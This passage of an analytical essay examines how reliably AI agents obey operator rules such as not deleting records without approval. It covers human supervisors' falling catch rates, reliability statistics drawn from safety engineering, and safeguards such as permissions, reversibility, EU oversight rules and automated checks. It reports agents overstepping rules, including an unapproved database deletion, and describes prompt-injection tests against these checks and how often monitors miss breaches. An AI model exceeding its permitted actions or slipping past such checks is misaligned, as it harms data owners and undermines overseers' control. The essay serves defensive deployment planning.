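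This curve is assumed rather than measured, and it requires the supervisor to learn eventually about every breach, including those nobody stopped. If the supervisor looks back over 99 occasions instead of nine, the peak moves to 99% adherence and shrinks to 0.4%. But some peak in the middle is hard to avoid if people catch nearly every breach by a very disobedient agent, since a perfectly obedient agent has no breaches to miss. Uncaught breaches rise with adherence wherever the share of breaches missed grows proportionally faster than the breach rate falls.

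Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* derives a similar shape without assuming any carelessness. In its model, a recruiter judging whether a job candidate is strong or weak can either accept an AI's signal or spend effort C to find out for certain. A correct decision is worth 1, so a sensible recruiter investigates only when the chance of a mistake is greater than C. The recruiter makes mistakes only when the signal is somewhere between worthless and perfect, because a worthless signal is always investigated and a perfect one never needs to be.

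For example, if half the candidates are strong and C is 0.1, his formulas give mistakes in 1.0% of decisions when the AI would be right 75% of the time on its own, 1.6% when it would be right 87.5% of the time, and 0.7% when it would be right 97% of the time.

But this recruiter isn't worse off at the peak, because the chance of a mistake never exceeds C and the saved effort outweighs the mistakes. A peak in errors becomes a problem when people overestimate the AI, or when the person who saves the effort isn't the one harmed by the errors. For example, an engineer who stops reading an agent's commands saves an hour, but if the agent deletes a database, the customers lose their bookings.

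People can also put in less effort when an agent improves, even if it still breaks rules just as often. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model an AI tool that either works or fails. If the tool becomes more useful when it works but fails just as often, people put in less effort, and under some conditions average output falls. The paper also describes another model, in which an employer may prefer a less reliable tool because a reliable one is harder and more expensive to monitor.

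### Recruiters given better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelancing site. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's actual score. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, a perfect AI, or one that was right about 85% or 75% of the time. The recruiters with AI knew roughly how accurate theirs was, and every recruiter could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted. The analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

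Recruiters without AI made the right decision 72.3% of the time and spent about 20 seconds on each application. For those with an imperfect AI, the results were:

| | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Recommendations followed | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 75.4% | 74.4% |

*Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Harvard's HBS AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking". The difference in time is clear, but the difference in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The worse AI comes out ahead only on a ten-point scale that also accounts for recruiters' confidence, where the gap is about 0.2 points and borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

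The share of the AI's mistakes that recruiters corrected is more relevant to the loss model. Dell'Acqua doesn't report this, but his averages allow a rough estimate, because each decision was a yes or a no, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produced a right decision. Recruiters apparently corrected about 95% of the worse AI's mistakes but only about half of the better AI's. The better AI made fewer mistakes, but more of them went uncorrected, about 7% of all decisions compared with 1.4% for the worse AI.

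This matches the illustration with the attentive supervisor. It had little effect on overall accuracy because recruiters with the worse AI also overrode more of its correct advice (in about 23% of all decisions, compared with 18% for those with the better AI). The loss model leaves out such mistaken overrides, but a supervisor who blocks many harmless actions wastes a lot of work as well as catching more breaches. The 95% estimate is suspiciously high for people who were right only 72% of the time without help, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

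Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises a more basic objection, which is that the recruiters relied too little on the better AI in this task. It would have been right 85% of the time if they had always obeyed it, but their interventions lowered that to 74%. Collins also points out that the two descriptions of the AI differed in several phrases as well as in the accuracy figure. For example, one mentioned "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", so it isn't clear what the recruiters were reacting to. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

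His objection is weaker when a person is supervising an agent, because the supervisor often knows things the agent doesn't, such as which emails matter. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence that people check a more accurate system less, and weaker evidence that they end up worse off with it. Both AIs were also wrong far more often than a well-behaved agent breaks a rule.

Catch rates may not fall smoothly as reliability rises. In an older experiment, reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 people in a similar flight simulation. The automated routine always missed two of every 16 malfunctions for some people and seven for others. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they caught what the routine missed. If they really were equally good at this, the more reliable routine was safer.

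Steadiness mattered much more, as it did in the 1993 experiment. People in that experiment caught 33% of the malfunctions missed by a steady routine and 82% of those missed by a varying one. At those rates, a steady routine that missed two malfunctions in 16 would leave about 8% of all malfunctions uncaught. A routine that alternated between missing two and missing seven would leave about 5% uncaught, although it missed more than twice as many itself. So automation that was worse on average could be safer, because its lapses were frequent enough to keep people watching for them. The groups were small, and the researchers only speculated about what would happen at 99% reliability.

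### What makes a partial rule harmful

Partial compliance is more dangerous than none only if the supervisor was paying attention to begin with. An engineer who reads every command an agent proposes for a live database catches most mistakes, so becoming less careful would let more of them through than it would for someone who already approves prompts by habit.

Skill can decline along with attention. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who keep their skills partly by dealing with an AI's failures. The share of cases in which they must stay actively engaged to avoid losing skill is

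h_min = γ / (φ × π + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much skill people gain from dealing with failures, and γ is how fast skill fades when they aren't engaged. To take an example, suppose γ is one fiftieth of φ. If the AI fails 20% of the time, people need to be engaged in about 9% of cases. If it fails 2% of the time, they need to be engaged in 50%. For radiologists, the paper's own estimate is more than nine cases in ten. The requirement is lower if people also learn from checking correct work, and a supervisor of agents may need less skill than a radiologist. But the formula does suggest that the catch rate can go on falling after people have settled into a routine.

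Breaches also have to be hard to notice. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

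People also become more careful for a while after a failure they notice. In interviews before the experiment, one person said that seeing an AI cite an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Unnoticed breaches have no such effect. In the model where a supervisor looks back over nine occasions, a supervisor who never learns about missed breaches would stay inattentive for longer and miss more breaches at every level of adherence between never and always.

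Inattention at the moment of a breach is much more dangerous when the harm is irreversible. But *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a reliable undo function lets agents guess and fail more often, and that it saves developers time while other people deal with the constant reversals. The paper recommends a permanent record of every reversal that counts against the agent responsible, much as airlines record near misses. It offers no measurements to support its argument, but such a record would also help with silent breaches, because supervisors would learn about failures that did no lasting harm.

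The last condition is that access grows as trust does. Some of this growth is modest. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes than those who don't, though they may have been busier to begin with. If that means 25% more risky occasions, the share ending in an uncaught breach has to fall by only a fifth to keep the total loss the same. A new kind of access can increase the risk far more. Moving an agent from a test copy to a live database might multiply the harm of one wrongful deletion by a thousand, and few rules reduce breaches enough to offset that.

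### When nobody was checking

Defenders of written rules can reply that most operators have no attentive supervisor in the first place. If a supervisor who catches 17% of breaches, as in the second illustration, stops checking, the share missed rises from 83% to 100%, a factor of only 1.2. A rule that cuts breaches by more than that factor therefore reduces the loss, as long as access stays the same. If nobody was checking before the rule, any drop in breaches reduces the loss.

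The reply also holds for supervisors who are fairly attentive. The people in Yan's experiment who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the oversteps, so about 16% of all actions were uncaught oversteps. If an agent breaks a rule on 2% of risky occasions and its supervisor catches only 13.6% of the breaches, uncaught breaches occur on about 1.7% of those occasions. The two experiments involved different people and tasks, but the gap is large enough to remain even if these figures are considerably off.

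Research on other safety measures also suggests that people usually undo only part of the benefit by taking more risks in response, which psychologists call "risk compensation". *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people did come closer to someone in a mask, but that compensation was "at best partial". *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews mixed evidence on cycle helmets. In one study men rode faster with a helmet on, while in another helmets made no difference to speed. A meta-analysis found that helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of any harmful effect.

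The comparison with helmets is limited because an operator can give an agent ten times as much work in an afternoon, while a helmet doesn't let anyone cycle ten times as far. The reply works best for agents that people would have used anyway, with the same access and just as little checking. If an operator connects an agent to a live system only because it seems to follow its rules, the agent would otherwise have had no access to that system. Every uncaught breach there therefore adds harm that the value of the agent's work has to outweigh.

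## How a measured compliance rate should decide deployment

An adherence rate of 98% may be far better than an operator needs, or far too low. That depends on how often the agent has a chance to break the rule and how much harm a breach does. An operator can work out the required rate before testing anything, by deciding how much harm would be acceptable and calculating backwards:

1. Name the breach precisely enough to count it. A tester can count "deletes a customer record without approval" but not "misuses the database".
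2. Judge how much harm one breach would do and whether anyone could undo it. Anthropic grades harm from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.
3. Estimate how many risky occasions the agent will meet in a year. A trial period in which the agent only proposes actions can provide a first count.
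4. Decide how many uncaught breaches would be tolerable in a year. Test results can't settle this, because it depends on what the agent's work is worth and who would suffer the harm.
5. Divide the tolerable number by the number of risky occasions. The result is the highest acceptable breach rate if nobody catches any breaches.
6. Work out whether testing could show that the agent meets this rate. By the 3/N rule, supporting a breach rate below b with 95% confidence takes about 3/b independent trials without a breach.

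If a supervisor or an automated check catches some breaches, the agent itself can be less reliable. With T tolerable breaches a year, n risky occasions and a catch rate of d, the highest acceptable breach rate is

b = T / (n × (1 − d))

This rearranges the earlier formula for expected loss, and the choice of T now reflects the harm of a breach. Until the operator has measured the catch rate on the agent's own breaches, the safe assumption is that d is zero.

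### A style rule and a deletion rule

Suppose a publisher has an agent draft articles under a style rule to write numbers below ten as words. Another company has an agent maintain its live database under a rule never to delete records without approval. A copy editor can fix a style error in a few seconds, but an unapproved deletion could stop the second company's business for days.

| | Drafting assistant | Database agent |
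|---|---|---|
| Risky occasions in a year | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Tolerable breaches | 200 a year | One in ten years |
| Highest acceptable breach rate | 5% | 0.005% |
| Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | 60 | 60,000 |

The publisher can keep its rule as a written instruction. It could run its test in a day, and even five breaches in 210 drafts would support a breach rate below 5%.

The database agent would take 30 years of ordinary work to encounter 60,000 risky occasions. For 99% confidence, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives a multiplier of 4.6 instead of 3, so the company would need about 92,000 clean trials. One breach in ten years is only an average, so an agent with exactly that rate would still have about a 10% chance of a wrongful deletion in its first year.

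Existing evidence falls well short of this. Yang and colleagues saw no violations in 384 runs, which puts the upper bound on the violation rate at 0.8%, or up to 16 wrongful deletions a year. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists users' override attempts 99.99% of the time. If the database agent followed its rule at that rate, it would still break the rule about once in five years, twice as often as the company can tolerate.

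The OpenAI figure also doesn't measure how often an agent breaks an operator's own rule. Developers' published figures mostly describe resistance to attacks, or the share of dangerous commands that a check blocks, on test cases that the developer or its contractors chose. These figures can help an operator compare models, but they can't replace a test of the operator's own rule in its own work.

The company should still write down the deletion rule, since doing so makes an agent less likely to attempt a prohibited deletion, but it also needs an enforced limit.

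### Target failure rates in safety engineering

Engineers who design industrial safety systems also start with the harm that could occur. Their main international standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical and electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as one that opens a relief valve when a chemical vessel overheats. Engineers estimate the risk without the system, compare it with the risk they can tolerate, and use the gap to decide how reliable the system must be. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* explains that the standard defines four safety integrity levels, with level 4 for protection against the highest risks.

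Each level has a target failure rate. For systems that have to act at most once a year, level 1 allows one dangerous failure in 10 demands and level 4 allows one in 10,000, according to the instrument maker Pepperl+Fuchs. For systems that have to act more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. Level 1 allows one in 100,000 hours, and level 2 allows one in a million hours.

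A breach rate of 0.005% per occasion would fall within level 4 if the database agent met at most one risky occasion a year. It meets 2,000, so the hourly limits are the right comparison. At that rate, the agent would breach about once in ten years, or once in about 88,000 hours, which falls just short of level 1. The company's target is therefore looser than the standard's weakest target for a system in frequent use, and supporting it would still take 60,000 trials without a breach.

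According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the standard recommends development methods rather than requiring engineers to prove that their software meets its target. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated the required reliability to an assessor. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at level 4, while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

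### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

The classic argument comes from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer who knows nothing else about it. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running that long again without failure. Critical systems on civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This limit is reasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But a system would have to run without failure for a billion hours before it had an even chance of running for another billion.

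The same formula works for an agent if we count risky occasions instead of hours. After 384 clean trials, the database agent would have a 16% chance of getting through its first year without a breach. After 60,000, it would have a 75% chance of getting through ten years without one.

Littlewood and Strigini also examined whether other evidence, such as the developer's record, could make up the difference. If all n of the developer's earlier products met their targets, and we start with no opinion about its methods, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row give an encouraging 90%, but that still leaves a one in ten chance that the new product falls short.

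Another possible basis for confidence is a history of finding and fixing faults. This brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In tests of a command and control system, increasing the average time between failures 3.6-fold took almost 12 times as much total testing. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so only a long run without failures afterwards can restore confidence. An operator who edits the instruction file after each breach, or moves to a new model version, faces the same problem.

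At NASA, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, one copy under test would take more than a million years on average to fail, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure. Extrapolating from the rate at which debugging improves a program didn't help enough. For one experimental program, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

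Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can do. They rejected the view, for which this work is sometimes cited, that the limit is fixed at a figure such as one failure in 10,000 demands. By then, they wrote, cheaper computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so the main doubts were whether the simulation and the method of judging the results could be trusted.

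### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

The database agent's target is far less strict than an aircraft's, and its operator can run tests much faster than risky occasions arise in use. Butler and Finelli allowed for systems that can be tested faster than they operate. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a day needs only 1.3 years. The database agent meets five or six risky occasions a day. If a staged trial takes five minutes, 100 copies of the agent could complete 60,000 trials in about 50 hours.

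So a company with enough money could run the trials, but it would be difficult to make them represent the agent's real work. Ladkin and Littlewood say that the calculation is valid only if the inputs in testing and in use have identical, not just similar, distributions. They describe software that stops doing its critical job when a specific combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. A flawless record without that combination wouldn't reveal the failure. The size of the real inbox apparently triggered the failure of Summer Yue's agent in the same way.

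This condition is hard to meet even for a controller that reads a few sensors. It is harder for an agent, which reads whatever people write, and some of those people may be looking for wording that makes it fail. The company would need 60,000 different situations and probably could not write that many realistic ones.

The trials also have to be independent, and testers have to detect every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the Linux operating system deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at startup as a source of random numbers, so one run can affect the next. An agent that saves notes between sessions carries over much more. Testers can detect every breach of the deletion rule, since ordinary software can compare the database before and after each trial. Breaches of a rule such as "do not share this with people who need not know" are much harder to detect.

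Language models also differ from conventional programs in how they fail. Butler and Finelli treat a program as either correct or incorrect, so chance affects only which inputs it receives. A language model adds its own randomness, so an agent that handles a situation correctly once may fail in the same situation later. An engineer can often trace a conventional fault to specific lines of code and correct them, whereas retraining a model to prevent one kind of breach may change its behaviour in other situations.

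Operators also can't fall back on approved development methods, as the standard lets engineers do. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that specialists still disagreed about how much reliability those methods guarantee, even for conventional software. The evidence is weaker still for language models, given Lindsey's account of how often alignment training fails to carry over. A third edition of the standard, IEC 61508, is due in early 2027, and IEC lists a clarification on artificial intelligence among the draft's changes.

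### What to do when the rate falls short

Suppose the company's tests suggest that its agent breaks the deletion rule on 1% of risky occasions. That would mean 20 breaches a year, 200 times the tolerable number. The company has six main options:

| Option | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the limit | Prevents the breach, if the limit covers every route | Blocks some wanted actions and needs maintenance |
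| Narrow the agent's access | Reduces the number of risky occasions or what is at stake | The agent can do fewer tasks |
| Make actions reversible | Reduces the harm of a breach | Storage, delays and time spent on recovery |
| Require consultation | Lets a person stop some breaches | Staff time and interrupted work |
| Add an automated check | Stops some breaches without a person | Computing costs and wrongly blocked actions |
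| Do not deploy | Removes the risk from the agent | All of the agent's usefulness |

Enforcement is the obvious choice for the database agent. The company can remove the agent's permission to delete records, which is more dependable than a hook that searches commands for forbidden text, and then it only has to test the permission. If staff have to make 300 legitimate deletions a year themselves, at five minutes each, the limit adds 25 hours of work. That is a small amount of work to protect a live database, but the same limit would make an agent useless if its whole job were to clear out old records.

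Developers also use enforced limits on their own models. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it now runs frontier training without live internet access. It had already moved model-written code into stronger sandboxes, according to SecurityWeek.

Narrower access is a compromise for an agent that must be able to delete something. If the company confines the agent to a few less important tables, cutting its risky occasions from 2,000 a year to 200, the acceptable breach rate rises to 0.05% and the number of clean trials required falls to 6,000. But the company loses whatever the agent did in the other tables. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a design that keeps more of that usefulness by having one component plan the work and another carry it out with stricter permissions. The extra step adds delay and another component to maintain.

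Making deletions reversible can do more, because the company can then accept more breaches. If deleted records stay recoverable for 30 days and restoring them takes an hour, the company might tolerate ten wrongful deletions a year. The acceptable breach rate is then 0.5%, which 600 trials without a breach could support. The agent in this example would still break the rule twice that often. Reversibility also doesn't help with leaks, and it only helps with deletions if somebody notices them within the 30 days. Keeping deleted records may also conflict with a customer's request to erase personal data.

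### Consultation and the EU's rule on human oversight

If the agent has to ask a person before each risky action, that person must catch 99.5% of its breaches to cut them from 20 a year to one every ten years. Anthropic's professional testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Reading 2,000 requests a year at one minute each would take about 33 hours, and a minute may not be enough to check what a database command will do. Asking a person makes more sense for a few irreversible actions, because the reviewer can spend longer on each one and sees fewer routine requests that could make approval a habit.

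European law relies partly on human supervision too. *Article 14* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match each system's risks and autonomy. Supervisors must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control, which Yue lacked on her phone, and the system must then halt in a safe state.

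Article 14 also says that supervisors must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. Awareness seems to be a weak remedy. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, experiencing a failure first-hand did far more than a warning to stop students overlooking the first fault that the aid missed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That context includes an operator's own choices, such as how many requests each reviewer handles.

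These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices and machinery among the products. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, but one that maintains an ordinary company's database probably wouldn't. Either way, an operator can't assume a high catch rate just because a person is authorized to intervene.

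### Automated checks and the decision not to deploy

An instruction and a check can be enough together even when neither is enough alone, depending on how many breaches the company can tolerate. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. At that rate, a check would reduce the database agent's 20 breaches a year to about two, still 22 times as many as the company can tolerate. But if deleted records were recoverable and the company could tolerate ten wrongful deletions a year, the check would have to catch only half of them.

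The agent and the check can fail together, as can different versions of a program in conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program so that one version could compensate for another's faults. This redundancy improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them.

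Recent tests of auto mode give some idea of how much a developer can improve such a check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic about some that the check missed. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it let through about 2% of those the old one had caught.

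Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, repeated ten times each, so the success rate on new scenarios of the same kind could be as high as about 4%. It is also hard to tell from this result how much the check contributes, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. OpenAI's equivalent check cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to about 6%, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

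A check uses extra computing and interrupts some work. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, auto mode blocks something in about 10% of sessions. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so an agent that runs overnight may stop and wait until morning. Anthropic has also added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the check should never approve even if the user asks. This helps when the check would otherwise mistake a vague request for consent, but a model still has to recognise that an action belongs in the category.

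Some rules, such as one about which colleagues may know of a planned merger, protect against severe harm but can't be enforced through permissions. If narrower access and careful review can't reduce the risk enough, the operator should keep the agent away from that work. David C gives the same advice about prompt injection. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that an organisation could instead accept a less strict target, at least at first, if it openly treats this as a decision about acceptable risk and claims no more than its tests can support.

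Keeping the agent out still leaves some risk, because people make mistakes too. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot might reduce the overall danger because human surgeons also fail. If the company's own staff wrongly delete live data once every three years, an agent that did so once every five years would be an improvement, even though it would miss the target of once every ten years. The company would still need good evidence of that lower rate. It corresponds to 0.01% of risky occasions, so supporting it would take about 30,000 trials without a wrong deletion.
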